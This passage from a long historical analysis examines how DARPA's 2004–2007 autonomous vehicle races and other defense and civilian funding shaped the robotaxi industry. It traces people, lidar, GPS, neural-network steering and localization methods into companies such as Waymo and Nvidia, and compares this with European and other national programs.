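Stanley's lasers could find obstacles only about 22 meters ahead. That was enough for 25 miles per hour, but the team thought Stanley needed to reach 35, so it also used a camera. The Autonomous Land Vehicle had identified road in the 1980s with a fixed formula for color, but Stanley learned the road's color as it drove. It sampled the patch of ground just ahead that the lasers had found to be flat, then looked for the same colors farther away. It could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. The camera controlled only the car's speed, but without it Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, which was the time of the second-place finisher, Sandstorm.

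Testing probably mattered as much as either method. In December 2004 Stanley averaged about one mile between failures serious enough for a human to take over, and by July 2005 it averaged 20. If failures happen at random, a car that averages 20 miles between them has a e^(−132/20) ≈ 0.0014 probability of finishing a 132-mile race. Stanley then covered its last 418 miles before the qualifying rounds without a failure. The Red Team had complained after the 2004 race that it lacked time to check its software.

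Carnegie Mellon came second and third in 2005, with Sandstorm and a newer vehicle called H1ghlander. The team dealt with shaking mechanically, using gyroscopes and a gimbal to steady a lidar. A team from Metairie, Louisiana, was fourth, 37 minutes behind the winner. No single invention can explain why vehicles with such different designs finished so close together. The lasers, GPS receivers and computers were mostly commercial products, and the race gave teams a reason to combine them into a reliable system.

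### What the city course added

The 2005 race left out much of what makes driving hard. When Stanley caught up with H1ghlander, DARPA paused H1ghlander so that Stanley could pass it while it was stopped. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic.

DARPA (2006) announced the third race, the Urban Challenge, as a simulated military supply mission in a mock city. Vehicles had to merge into moving traffic, use traffic circles and cross busy intersections. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 DARPA officials judged the driving with the help of the California Driver Handbook. The ranking depended on driving behavior as well as time.

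Software for driving in traffic has to respond to moving vehicles as well as locate fixed obstacles such as rocks. At a four-way stop, a car has to work out which vehicles arrived first, estimate how fast the others are moving, wait its turn, and eventually go if another vehicle fails to take its turn. The route was also no longer fixed, so vehicles had to choose between streets.

Carnegie Mellon's entry, a Chevrolet Tahoe called Boss, handled these decisions at three levels. One part of its software chose a route through the road network, another decided when to change lanes or enter an intersection, and a third worked out the exact path and speed. Boss won in just over four hours, and DARPA records that Stanford's Junior, a Volkswagen Passat, crossed the finish line 19 minutes later. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, which made it much simpler than a real city.

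DARPA's choice of a city setting for the 2007 race is the best evidence from the races that defense funding steered research. In the same years, DARPA's off-road programs were paying for robots that could recognize passable ground among rocks and vegetation. Stanley could not tell tall grass from rocks, and the 2005 race did not require it to. A supply run through city streets is a military task, but it also closely resembles a taxi ride. Researchers who entered the 2007 race therefore spent a year or more on problems that a robotaxi company would later have to solve.

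### What DARPA paid and what it got

Tether put the cost of the 2004 race at about $13 million, including the purse. Nobody won, so DARPA spent about $12 million. The 2005 race cost $7.8 million to run, plus the $2 million prize. In 2007 DARPA offered 11 teams up to $1 million each in development money and $3.5 million in prizes, for a total of up to $14.5 million before running costs. If the 2007 race cost as much to run as the 2005 one, the three races cost DARPA up to about $44 million.

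Tether also estimated that the teams' research in 2004 was worth at least four or five times what DARPA had spent, or $52 million to $65 million. This is hard to believe. The Red Team appeared to be the biggest spender, with an estimated $3 million in parts and labor. The Golem Group's leader largely paid for his truck with winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and another team, with only two people, nearly matched the Red Team's distance. If the 15 finalists spent an average of $1 million each and the other 91 applicants an average of $100,000, the total would be about $24 million, or about twice DARPA's cost.

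A similar estimate is possible for 2005, when the 43 semifinalist teams had more than 1,000 members. If each member gave three months of work, at $100,000 a year, the labor was worth $25 million, about two and a half times what DARPA spent. Both estimates rest on guesses about the average team, but they suggest that Tether's multiple was too high.

Even a multiple of two could overstate the new spending, because professors and corporate engineers would have been working on something anyway, perhaps on driving. The teams' budgets do not show how much of their spending the races caused. Companies were interested enough to sponsor teams before any vehicle had finished a race. Boeing, Caterpillar, Intel and Google were among the Red Team's donors in 2004, five years before Google started its own self-driving car project. Stanford's main supporters included Volkswagen, a venture capital firm and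 the energy-drink company Red Bull.

The leverage figures also leave out the earlier research that teams inherited. DARPA did not let teams charge expenses to government contracts, but it did let them use government-funded software or test ranges that were available to everyone. Stanley used a communications toolkit from Carnegie Mellon, and Thrun and colleagues compare their use of a human driver's example to the university's earlier work on the Navlab vans. Kay notes that the races were only a small share of DARPA's research in this area. The $2 million prize came from DARPA's land warfare account, which had also funded vehicles for the Army's Future Combat Systems program.

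By 2007 DARPA was relying much less on prizes. The development money for teams was up to three times the purse, and DARPA chose the recipients from written proposals, as it would for an ordinary research contract. Brian Schimpf, who led the artificial intelligence group on Cornell's team, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2006) that the difference from the previous race was that "we have funding to do this". The 2007 race, the most relevant of the three to robotaxis, therefore owed the most to conventional defense funding.

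### Did the races change the field?

One of DARPA's stated goals for the 2005 race was a demonstration that could "shift perceptions" among engineers and military officers, and it later displayed the five finishing vehicles in the Pentagon courtyard. DARPA also wanted to attract newcomers, and 160 of the 195 applicants in 2005 had not applied the year before. Teams published technical papers on their vehicles, so others could copy what worked.

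The best argument for the races' importance is that they made driverless cars credible, which doesn't depend on their having produced a new invention. An executive who proposed a driverless car before 2004 would have had to overcome the view that it was decades away, but after 2007 could point to six vehicles that had driven among traffic and to the people who had built them. Google hired from this group. The fixed date and public result probably helped too, since university teams can otherwise report steady progress for years without having to find out whether the whole system works.

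The evidence for this argument comes mainly from people with a stake in it. Tether and Kurjanowicz ran the races. Grayson, who calls the pace of progress "almost mind-boggling", was a DARPA deputy program manager at the first race. Sebastian Thrun was the leader of the winning team when he predicted, in Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, that autonomous vehicles would be "as important as the Internet". They saw the events at first hand and may well be right, but they were unlikely to conclude that the races had made little difference.

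Hindsight also makes the races' influence harder to judge. After the 2004 race, when no vehicle had covered more than about 5 percent of the course, Tether said it "didn't matter to us" whether anyone finished, a standard by which the race could not fail. The races became famous as the origin of an industry because an industry followed. A fair assessment would also count DARPA's later contests, including one for disaster-response robots.

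Many of the strongest teams were already working in the field before the races. FCW reported that many entrants in 2007 came out of existing university robotics programs, and Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles since the 1980s. Its victory in 2007 is therefore weak evidence that the race created its abilities. The newcomers are better evidence of the races' effect, but the community was less stable than DARPA's account suggests. Only 35 of the 2004 teams, about a third, applied again in 2005.

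The races also had no comparison group. A researcher could compare the careers of people on the 23 teams in the 2005 final with those of people on the 20 teams that narrowly missed it. That would help show how competing in the final affected a team, but it would miss any effect on the whole field, because the teams that missed the final, their sponsors and the carmakers all saw the same race.

The pace of improvement is the strongest evidence that the races sped up development. Stanford's car, Stanley, went from one mile between failures to more than 400 in about ten months, a much larger gain than computers made in that time. Some of that gain is typical of any project's first year. But the Stanford team formed in July 2004, a month after DARPA announced the second race, with the aim of finishing it. Without the race, the car would probably not have existed in 2005. This suggests that the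 race sped up at least some work, though by how many months or years is unclear.

### Evidence from other prizes

Research on inducement prizes helps explain why so many teams entered a race they were unlikely to win. Kay compares the DARPA races with two spacecraft prizes. Scaled Composites spent about $30 million to win the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. In a lunar lander contest, Masten Space Systems won $1.15 million, less than half of the roughly $2.5 million its entry had cost. Both companies spent more than they won, so they must also have wanted something other than the prize money. Kay suggests knowledge, reputation and later business.

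In 2006, DARPA accidentally tested whether teams would enter without prize money. Its authority to pay prizes was due to expire five weeks before the Urban Challenge, and Congress at first declined to extend it. Princeton's team reported in PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* that the winners would get trophies instead, and wondered how many teams would still enter. Seventy-eight did, besides the 11 with DARPA funding. The cash prizes were back by February 2007. Money was clearly not the only attraction. Applications were less than half of the 2005 total, but the task was also much harder, so the drop does not show how much the money mattered.

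DARPA's move from a pure prize in 2004 to a mixture of prizes and grants in 2007 fits a 1983 model by Brian Wright, which Schroeder summarizes in *Prizes as a Means to Foster Innovation*. The model compares prizes, patents and contracts when researchers and sponsors have different information. Prizes tend to work best when the chance of success is moderate and extra money would not attract much extra research, while contracts work best when success is likely and researchers respond readily to money. By 2007 success had become more likely, and the number of applicants had risen 84 percent when DARPA doubled the purse in 2005, although publicity from the first race may explain part of that increase.

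Neither Kay nor Schroeder can say how often prizes work, because both study the DARPA races and the Ansari X Prize, and Kay chose contests that people already regarded as successes. Kay also relies partly on interviews with the contests' managers and participants, who again have a stake in the findings. It would be at least as useful to study a prize that attracted good teams but led to no industry.

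## Following people, parts and methods into commercial vehicles

### Google's first hires

Google started its self-driving car project in early 2009, little more than a year after the last DARPA race. Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020) recounts that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. Page had flown in to watch the 2007 race and knew Sebastian Thrun, one of the leaders of Stanford's team. New Equipment Digest (2017) reports that Page told Thrun to build a dream team, and that Thrun's first hires had all taken part in the 2007 race. They were Mike Montemerlo, Chris Urmson, Anthony Levandowski, Dirk Haehnel and Dmitri Dolgov.

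The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that by October 2010 the team had about 15 members, eight of whom had past or present ties to the university. The team's eight cars used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss, the university's winning vehicle from 2007.

Some of these people had begun their training before the races. Montemerlo finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2003, before the first race. Urmson was a graduate student there in 1999, when he met Drew Bagnell, a fellow student with whom he later founded a company, according to Fortune (2017). DARPA's earlier funding of Carnegie Mellon may have done more to train them than the races did, though Google learned whom to hire from the races.

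Harris's *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car* gives a rival account of how the project began, with Levandowski in the leading role. His small company, 510 Systems, developed camera and positioning equipment for Google's Street View. In 2008 a television program asked him for a car that could deliver a pizza by itself. His colleagues converted a Toyota Prius within a few weeks, using positioning software they had written for surveyors and a lidar map they had made of the route beforehand. While police kept other traffic away, the car crossed San Francisco's Bay Bridge, but it then scraped a wall because nobody had programmed in the car's width. Within months Page and Brin were funding Thrun and Levandowski, and 510 Systems did most of the hardware work on Google's early cars.

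This account gives commercial mapping much more of the credit. But Levandowski had found his vocation by entering a robotic motorcycle in DARPA's 2005 race, and the company that made his Street View camera had sponsored the motorcycle. So the dispute is mostly over which race entrant mattered more.

Larry Burns, who ran research at General Motors during the races, says that car company chiefs then expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. He credits Google's founders with bringing it forward "by at least a decade". He was consulting for Waymo, formerly Google's car project, when he said this. His estimate is of Google's effect, so DARPA can share the credit only if Google would otherwise have started later or not at all. That is plausible, since Page watched the race and hired from it. But Google also had plenty of money and a mapping business, while General Motors, the lead sponsor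 of the winning team, went bankrupt in 2009.

### The companies that followed

WIPO charts nine race veterans and the companies they joined or founded. Because the chart starts from the veterans, it cannot show how many founders came from elsewhere, so it helps to start from the companies instead.

| Company | Founders who took part in a DARPA race | Founders with no known part in one |
|---|---|---|
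| Waymo, as Google's project | Sebastian Thrun, Anthony Levandowski | |
| Aurora | Chris Urmson, Drew Bagnell | Sterling Anderson |
| Nuro | Dave Ferguson | Jiajun Zhu |
| Zoox | Jesse Levinson | Tim Kentley-Klay |
| Wayve | | Alex Kendall, Amar Shah |
| Waabi | | Raquel Urtasun |

That makes six founders from the races and six from outside. Adding Tesla, Mobileye or the Chinese firms would lower the races' share, but six out of twelve is a lot for a pool of perhaps a few thousand people. Racing may not have turned them into founders, though, because anyone in America who badly wanted to build a driverless car in 2005 had an obvious reason to enter. The races would have attracted future founders even if competing had no effect on them.

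The veterans' companies have had mixed fortunes. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. It completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, according to Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* collects trade news from December 2026 that mentions Aurora's driverless trucks. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020 and opened a robotaxi service in Las Vegas in 2025, and Nuro switched from delivery robots to licensing its software. Ford had committed to invest up to $1 billion in Argo AI, which Boss's software lead co-founded, but the company closed in 2022. Uber bought Levandowski's trucking company, Otto, soon after he started it.

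Torc, by contrast, was already a company when it entered the 2007 race with Virginia Tech and came third. Torc says it began working for the U.S. Department of Defense immediately afterward, and a department retrospective on the races lists its work on Marine Corps vehicles. By about 2021 it was developing highway trucks with Daimler. Ordinary defense contracts helped this small company get from the race to the commercial market, which a prize alone would not have done.

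### Velodyne's spinning lidar

The spinning lidar is the clearest example of a part that came out of the races. In February 2005, David Hall, whose company Velodyne made subwoofers, had the idea of entering that year's race. By September he had installed a prototype sensor on his vehicle, according to Velodyne Lidar. In Velodyne Lidar's *128 Lasers on the Car Go Round and Round* (2017), he recalls that he aligned its 64 lasers by hand over three days and was still writing code on the way to the starting line. The vehicle did not finish, and Hall gave up racing to sell the sensor. Five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 race used it to detect obstacles, according to Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne donates lidar and robotic artifacts to Smithsonian*.

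Each scanner on Stanley, the 2005 winner, swept a single line across the ground, so the car had to combine readings from different moments and allow for drift. Hall's sensor stacked 64 lasers at different angles on a spinning head, so one turn measured the car's whole surroundings. If a turn takes a tenth of a second, the typical drift error between its readings is less than a third of what it would be over a full second, because that error grows with the square root of the time gap.

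DARPA gave Hall a difficult problem, a deadline and then a group of customers, some of whom had DARPA grants. It did not fund the development of entries in 2005, and Hall won no prize. Without the race, he would have had little reason to build a driving sensor that year. Others would probably have built something similar eventually, because surveyors and mapmakers were already buying lidar, and industrial laser scanners were on sale. The race probably brought the sensor forward by a few years.

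### Satellites and motion sensors

Defense money created the Global Positioning System (GPS). According to Smithsonian Magazine, branches of the US armed forces had developed competing systems during the Cold War. The Defense Department launched the first satellite of the final system in 1978 and completed the set of 24 in the 1990s.

A GPS receiver measures how long a signal took to arrive from each satellite and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. A timing error of ten billionths of a second makes the distance wrong by three meters. Because the receiver's clock is inaccurate, the receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the clock error. Without a military reason, probably no one would have paid for two dozen satellites in the 1970s. The European Union later built a civilian system, Galileo, but only after GPS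 had proved useful. But much of the cost of GPS was for building and launching satellites, so GPS is evidence for the influence of military purchasing as well as research.

GPS signals are unreliable among tall buildings, so cars also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Position estimates from these sensors drift, because a constant error a in measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½at² after t seconds. With an error of 0.01 meters per second squared, the estimate is off by half a meter after ten seconds and 18 meters after a minute. The inertial sensors cover gaps in the GPS signal, and GPS corrects their drift.

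Armed forces developed inertial navigation for missiles and submarines, and DARPA supported research on tiny silicon versions in the 1990s. But carmakers wanted cheap sensors like these for airbags and stability control and ordered them in enormous numbers. Defense money therefore mattered much less for the small sensors than for the satellites.

### How ALVINN learned to steer

ALVINN, the neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vans, learned from examples. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the first version, which he trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images. It drove at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through the woods on campus. Training took half an hour, while his colleagues had needed many months to write conventional software that performed about as well.

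The generated pictures were a poor match for real roads, so Pomerleau switched to copying a human driver. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains the method. The software shrank each camera picture to 30 by 32 pixels and fed these 960 values to five hidden units, which fed 30 output units that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The whole network had only about 5,000 adjustable weights (960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950). While a person drove, the software adjusted the weights to bring each output closer to a target value:

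xᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/10)

Here dᵢ is the distance, in units, between output i and the person's steering direction. The target is 1 for an output exactly at that direction and falls smoothly on either side, reaching 0.41 three units away. Two slightly different views of a road therefore need only slightly different outputs, which makes learning easier.

Pomerleau's neural network, ALVINN, learned to steer a van from a person's driving, but a person who drives well never shows it how to recover from a mistake. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted each picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters, and calculated how the van should steer back to the center in each case. It also kept a varied set of 200 scenes so that training on a long straight stretch would not make the network worse at curves. After five minutes of training on a person's driving at four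 miles per hour, ALVINN could drive at 20, the van's top speed.

The Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the civilian National Science Foundation paid for the work. Some of DARPA's share came through Strategic Computing's road-following contract.

### From DARPA's DAVE to Nvidia

According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), DARPA returned to the idea in 2003 with a six-month project called DAVE. Larry Jackel, the program manager, had worked at AT&T's Bell Labs with several of the people he funded, including Yann LeCun. LeCun and his colleagues there had pioneered convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image and so do not have to learn each visual feature separately in every position.

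The DAVE team put two cameras on a 50-centimeter model car and recorded a person driving it by remote control around obstacles. According to New York University, where LeCun worked, the system used about 95,000 training frames, 71,900 adjustable parameters and four days of computing. The car could get through a cluttered backyard, but in complex surroundings it crashed about every 20 meters. DARPA still considered this good enough to justify a larger program, Learning Applied to Ground Robots.

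In 2015 the chipmaker Nvidia hired two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, to work on self-driving cars. Their first system, DAVE-2, had about 250,000 parameters and learned from about 72 hours of driving (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016, *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*). It turned camera pixels into steering commands, with no separate software for detecting lanes. Two extra cameras, left and right of center, showed the road as it would look from an off-center car, which solved the same problem as Pomerleau's shifted pictures. On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulations, that means about 12 takeovers an hour. By 2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometers of highway between takeovers.

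This is unusually good evidence that Nvidia's project grew out of DARPA-funded work. Two engineers worked on both DAVE and the Nvidia project, which took its name from DAVE, and the Nvidia papers acknowledge a debt to both DAVE and ALVINN. Jackel, the former DARPA manager, is a co-author, so he is partly describing his own work. The evidence that the DARPA projects were necessary is weaker, because the Nvidia team also credits convolutional networks from Bell Labs, large sets of labeled images, and graphics processors. ALVINN's basic idea changed little between 1989 and 2016, while computers improved enormously. Defense money probably kept the method alive, but it became useful only when computers were fast enough.

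The learned driving systems of 2025 and 2026 are further removed from DARPA. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes Nvidia's Alpamayo, which passes camera images and the car's recent motion to a model that handles both images and language. The model writes out reasons for a driving decision, and a second network turns these into acceleration and steering. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast network, which merges sensor data, with a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. Tesla and Wayve describe their systems as single networks. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, all three companies now train their networks end to end and are moving toward transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Google researchers invented the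 transformer for translation.

In their 2017 pitch for the company, Wayve's founders criticized the "classical robotics approach" of dividing driving into hand-engineered components. The DARPA race vehicles broadly took this approach. Bojarski and colleagues believe that machine learning played little or no part in the 2004 race, and Boss, the 2007 winner, had separate software for routes, decisions and motion. DARPA paid for early work on both sides of the industry's main technical argument, so its money cannot have pushed the field toward only one side.

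### Working out where the car is

Many driverless cars locate themselves with a method that Thrun and Montemerlo knew well before the races. The car gives a probability to each place where it might be, and updates these whenever a sensor reading arrives, using Bayes' rule:

P(place | reading) ∝ P(reading | place) × P(place)

Suppose a car could be at any of three points along a street, and GPS gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The lidar then detects a signpost. According to the map, that reading has a probability of 0.8 at the first point and 0.1 at each of the others. Multiplying the two probabilities for each point gives 0.16, 0.05 and 0.03, and dividing by their total gives about 0.67, 0.21 and 0.12. The first point is now the most likely, although the second was before the lidar reading. As the car moves, it shifts the probabilities along the street and repeats the process.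 A robot without a map can build one in much the same way, by treating the positions of landmarks as unknown too.

Thrun helped develop these methods at the University of Bonn and Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, partly on robots that guided visitors around museums. Montemerlo worked on them for his doctorate, and both men then took them to Stanford's race team and to Google. The methods can be traced from laboratory to company as clearly as DAVE can, but their funding was more mixed. German and American civilian agencies paid for some of the research, and DARPA paid for some. Laboratories in several countries were working on the same mathematics, so the method would very likely have existed without defense money. Levandowski's pizza car also drove by a map recorded in advance, using techniques from commercial surveying.

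### Why ancestry proves little

Mingardi's point that almost any invention has some public money in its history applies to military money too. If defense agencies paid for a fifth of the research behind modern machines, and a product draws on 20 independent earlier inventions, the chance that at least one had defense money is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. Finding one therefore shows very little about how much defense funding mattered. Civilian links are weak evidence for the same reason. A robotaxi's history also includes video games, airbags and subwoofers, but that doesn't show that any of them created the self-driving car.

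To show that an earlier technology was necessary, a historian has to ask what engineers would have used instead and how long they would have waited for it. The case is strong for GPS, since nobody else was about to launch the satellites, but weak for probabilistic localization, because so many groups were working on it.

Even if each part had a substitute, defense money could still have made a difference overall, because the substitutes might have arrived later. Suppose that without defense money lidar would have come three years later, the pool of experienced engineers four years later and satellite positioning ten years later. The robotaxi would then have come ten years later if people could work on all three at once, or 17 years later if each had to wait for the one before.

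### A robotaxi of 2026, part by part

Waymo's robotaxi service is the natural example, because the project began with people who had competed in the races and its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. The table divides the service into eight parts and compares it with Tesla's.

| Part | Early funders | Substitutes | How much defense money mattered | Tesla's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
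| Sensors | DARPA and Velodyne for lidar; armed forces for radar; mostly consumer markets for digital cameras | Industrial laser scanners, or cameras alone | Considerably for lidar; little for cameras | Cameras only |
| Positioning | US military for GPS; militaries and carmakers for inertial sensors | Matching sensor data to a map | Decisively for GPS | Also uses GPS |
| Maps | Google and surveying firms; civilian and defense agencies for the mathematics | Interpreting each street afresh | Somewhat, mainly through people | Less reliance on detailed maps |
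| Perception | AT&T, Google and universities; DARPA for some early work | Hand-written rules | A little | One network from camera to control |
| Planning | DARPA, through the 2007 race; later Google | Learning from human drivers | Considerably in 2009, less now | The same network |
| Processors | Defense buyers for early chips; video gamers for graphics chips | Other commercial chips | A lot in 1960, little since 2000 | Tesla's own chips |
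| Simulation | Armed forces for early flight simulators; games and car companies later | More testing on roads | A little | Also uses simulation |
| Capital | Google, then Alphabet and outside investors | Carmakers and other investors | Almost none directly | Tesla's customers and shareholders |

The sensors are the strongest link to the races. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls its combination of sensors "indispensable" because lidar measures shapes, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar works through heavy rain and fog. A carmaker could have bought the cameras and radar without DARPA's help. Lidar would probably have been available too, but later or in a worse form.

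Defense money's largest contribution to positioning was GPS, though a robotaxi depends on it less than a desert racer did. Stanley had to follow a list of GPS points through unfamiliar terrain, while Waymo's cars drive on streets the company has already mapped. Waymo updates these maps continuously and uses them as an extra input that helps in poor visibility. Commercial money paid for most of the mapping work, including Street View and the surveying business of 510 Systems.

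The influence of the races on perception and planning has faded. Waymo's engineers once used many specialized programs, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but found them impossible to maintain as the service grew. They have replaced most of them with a few large learned models. A separate system still checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Judging in the 2007 race was also based on traffic laws, but any company putting cars on public roads would have had to obey them anyway.

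Defense money helped pay for an early use of simulation, ALVINN's 1,200 artificial road pictures. In Waymo's far more capable simulator, other cars react when the simulated Waymo swerves, so engineers can test rare events without waiting for them to happen. The company simulates tens of billions of miles a week, and the early military work on simulators would be of little use to it without its commercial fleet and computers.

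The contrast is largest in capital. New Equipment Digest puts the total budget of the 2007 race at about $30 million. That would bring the cost of all three races to about $52 million, more than DARPA's published prizes and grants suggest. Wayve alone raised $1 billion in 2024. Defense money came early, when a small sum could attract many teams, but it did not pay for the long and expensive work of making the cars reliable enough for passengers.

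Tesla's system is a partial test of how much a robotaxi needs the people, parts and methods that came from the races. Tesla uses no lidar, and no race veteran founded the company. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reports that by November 2026 the system was serving riders in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with human drivers supervising. If camera-only cars become as safe as Waymo's, lidar will have been one of several routes to the robotaxi, and the case that the races created the industry will be weaker.

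The test is far from complete. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, Tesla had driven about one million miles without supervision by September 2026. That is about half a percent of Waymo's total. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president argues that better AI cannot make up for what a car's sensors fail to see. Waymo has an interest in that argument, since strict standards for sensors and testing would protect its lead. Tesla also started after Google's team had shown that cars could drive themselves on public roads. Its success would show that a company can do without lidar in 2026, but not that Google would have started its project in 2009 without the races.

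## Comparing countries and funders

In 1995 the most capable driverless car in highway traffic was probably German, but the large robotaxi fleets of 2026 are American and Chinese. Countries and civilian agencies that worked on autonomy without DARPA are the best available evidence of what would have happened without the defense money. The comparison is imperfect because their engineers read the same papers, bought the same chips and sometimes took money from their own armed forces.

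| Program | Main funders | Budget | Technical result | Commercial outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsukuba car, Japan, 1977 | Industry ministry | Unclear | Followed a guide rail at low speed | None directly |
| Munich vehicles, 1977–2003 | Armed forces' university, civilian ministries, Daimler-Benz, defense ministry | Unclear | More than 1,600 km of autonomous driving on one trip, 1995 | Driver assistance, through Daimler |
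| PROMETHEUS, Europe, 1987–1995 | Carmakers and governments | About €750 million | Two cars in three-lane traffic near Paris, 1994 | Driver assistance |
| Automated highway, US, 1994–1998 | Department of Transportation and companies | Roughly $200 million planned | Convoy of eight cars, 1997 | None |
| Mobileye, Israel, from 1999 | Carmakers and investors | $890 million from its 2014 share sale alone | Hazard detection with one camera | Chips in well over 100 million cars |
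| Future Challenge, China, from 2009 | Civilian science foundation | Perhaps 200 million yuan for the wider research plan | Annual contests on real roads | Trained engineers |
| DARPA races, US, 2004–2007 | DARPA | $44 million to $52 million | Six cars finished a city course, 2007 | Google's team and several start-ups |

### How the Munich van followed a road

Ernst Dickmanns, an aerospace engineer, joined the new University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich in 1975. Dickmanns (2015) recalls in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* that he expected ordinary microprocessors to become ten times faster every four or five years, "driven just by market forces". He therefore designed his system for cheap commercial chips, while DARPA was paying for special parallel computers.

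He also chose an easy road. The German Autobahn has no pedestrians, crossroads or traffic lights, and its engineers lay out curves by a fixed rule, in which curvature changes steadily with distance. On flat ground, two numbers describe the road ahead:

C(l) = C₀ + C₁l

Here C₀ is the curvature at the vehicle, C₁ is the rate at which it changes, and l is the distance ahead. For gentle curves, the road at distance L lies to one side of the vehicle's straight-ahead line by about

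y = C₀L²/2 + C₁L³/6

On a steady curve with a radius of 500 meters (C₀ = 0.002 per meter, C₁ = 0), the road 30 meters ahead is 0.9 meters off to the side.

The software started with an estimate of the road's shape and the van's position in the lane. It moved this estimate forward using the van's motion and calculated where the edges of the lane should appear in the next picture. Then it searched for them only in small windows around those places. The early hardware could read six squares of 32 by 32 pixels, about a ninth of a small video image. Finally, it corrected the estimate according to how far off the prediction had been:

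new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a weight that is larger when the measurements are more reliable. If the software predicted that the road was 0.9 meters to the side, measured it at 1.1 meters, and K was 0.25, the new estimate would be 0.95 meters. The real system corrected curvature, position and heading together. Engineers call this method a Kalman filter. Each estimate already contained the information from earlier pictures, so the computer could discard them.

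Dickmanns's van, VaMoRs, completed one processing cycle in 80 milliseconds. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) needed just over two seconds, according to its own engineers, though Dickmanns writes that nearly everyone else needed many seconds or even minutes. In 1987 VaMoRs reached its top speed of 96 km/h on a stretch of Autobahn that had not yet opened, while the ALV's top speed was about 20 km/h. Much of that difference came from the road, because the ALV had to handle hills and dirt shoulders, while VaMoRs had a smooth, empty highway that matched its equations.

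### Who paid for it

The university trains officers and belongs to the German defense ministry, so its ordinary budget is defense money. Its start-up funds paid for a simulator in which a camera was pointed at computer-drawn roads and, in 1984, for the van, both without Daimler-Benz's involvement.

Most of the outside money for Dickmanns's group was civilian. The federal research ministry paid for two researchers from 1982, and the German Science Foundation supported the work from 1984 to 1991. A joint project with Daimler-Benz ran under a research ministry scheme from 1986 to 1989. But by 1987 the defense ministry was also funding some work on autonomous driving through a European partnership, and in the early 1990s the group worked with defense companies on unpaved roads.

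Dickmanns says he chose the subject himself, and nothing suggests that an army set his early milestones, as DARPA did for the ALV. A professor at a civilian university would also have had some start-up money, though perhaps not enough for a simulator and a five-ton van. The armed forces also helped in a way that would not appear in a research budget. VaMoRs had military license plates and needed no civilian permit, so in 1992 the officer who licensed military vehicles could allow it to drive itself on public roads. Dickmanns says no other road vehicle in the world had such broad permission.

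### PROMETHEUS and the 1995 drive

Daimler-Benz began organizing PROMETHEUS in 1985, according to *Prometheus* (1994), a conference paper on the program. Public support came from national governments and through EUREKA, a European scheme for joint industrial research. The University of Portsmouth's *European Eureka Project* gives the total as €749 million, and Cerritos College's *European ITS Program* gives $700 million over seven years. Companies probably paid for much of this, although the Portsmouth source attributes the whole sum to EUREKA's member states. Italian grants covered about 34 percent of eligible costs in the second phase, according to CORDIS's *State aid for Italian companies participating in the EUREKA-PROMETHEUS project*. If the other governments paid the same share, the public contribution was about €255 million of the €749 million.

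PROMETHEUS's demonstrations covered emergency calls, fleet management, route guidance and ways of monitoring tire grip as well as driverless cars. Eureka's *Blueprint for a better tomorrow* calls the program the largest research project on driverless cars up to that time, which is misleading. Its budget doesn't show that Europe spent fifteen times as much as the DARPA races on the same problem.

Daimler-Benz originally wanted cars to steer by electric cables buried in the road. Dickmanns objected that this would tie cars to a track like trains, while cameras could also detect obstacles and use existing road markings. He credits his 1987 tests and "the DARPA-effort in the USA" with winning the carmakers over. Senior managers accepted autonomous driving as a goal only in 1991, and Daimler then asked for a car that could carry guests. In *Evolution of the "4-D Approach" to Dynamic Vision for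 Vehicles*, Dickmanns (2024) recalls that he agreed on condition that the project fund twenty researchers, and was surprised when it did. In 1994 his car, VaMP, and Daimler's twin car covered more than 1,000 km in traffic near Paris, at up to 130 km/h. They also changed lanes automatically once the safety driver agreed.

In November 1995 VaMP drove from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark, and back. Dyna Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a page on Dickmanns's website, gives these figures:

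- **Distance:** the computer controlled both steering and speed for more than 1,600 km.
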